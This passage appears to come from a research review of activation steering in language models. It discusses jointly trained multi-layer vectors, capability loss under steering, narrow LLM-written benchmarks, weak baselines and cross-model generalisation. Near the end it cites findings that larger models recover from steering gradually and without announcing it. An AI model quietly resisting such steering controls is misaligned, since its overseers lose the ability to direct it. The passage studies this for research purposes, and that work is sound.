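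Heyman and Vandeputte eased the problem of a narrow workable range by steering all layers with jointly trained vectors. Vectors fitted separately can make fluency worse, as they did in Llama-3.

A steered model can lose ability even when its text stays fluent. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering modestly reduced performance on other tasks, and Runjin Chen and colleagues found that MMLU scores fell under strong steering. Separate tests are needed to show whether spreading the steering across layers protects knowledge and reasoning as well as fluency.

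### Weaknesses in the tests

The 2025 surveys raise many of the same concerns. Wehner and colleagues list reliability, controlling several traits at once, and preserving a model's performance as open problems. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn of reduced performance and unreliable steering. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) adds that researchers have mainly worked on constructing steering signals, leaving open how to test their reliability in practice.

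The criticism that tests are too narrow is well founded. Tan and colleagues, Braun and colleagues, and Bhattarai and Alhanai all relied mostly on one family of multiple-choice questions written by a language model, so their agreement is less independent than three separate studies would suggest. But free text has problems too. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that also looked for gradual, unannounced recovery, but dropped it after it gave its top-scoring samples an average of 8.2 and blind human raters gave them 3.3.

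Weak or missing baselines matter most for claims about new methods. Curveball Steering's largest gain came against a linear baseline that hardly worked, and Cao and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning at very different doses. Comparisons with a random vector of the same length, steering at a single tuned layer, and a plain prompt would each rule out a simpler explanation with little extra work.

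*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa, function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, where the original studies had used a handful. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. This is only indirect evidence about LAT, since none of these methods adds a trait direction fitted to contrast pairs. The resistance results are a more specific reason for concern about relying on small models, because only the 70-billion-parameter model recovered at a substantial rate. A study limited to the small models that most steering research uses would have found almost no recovery.
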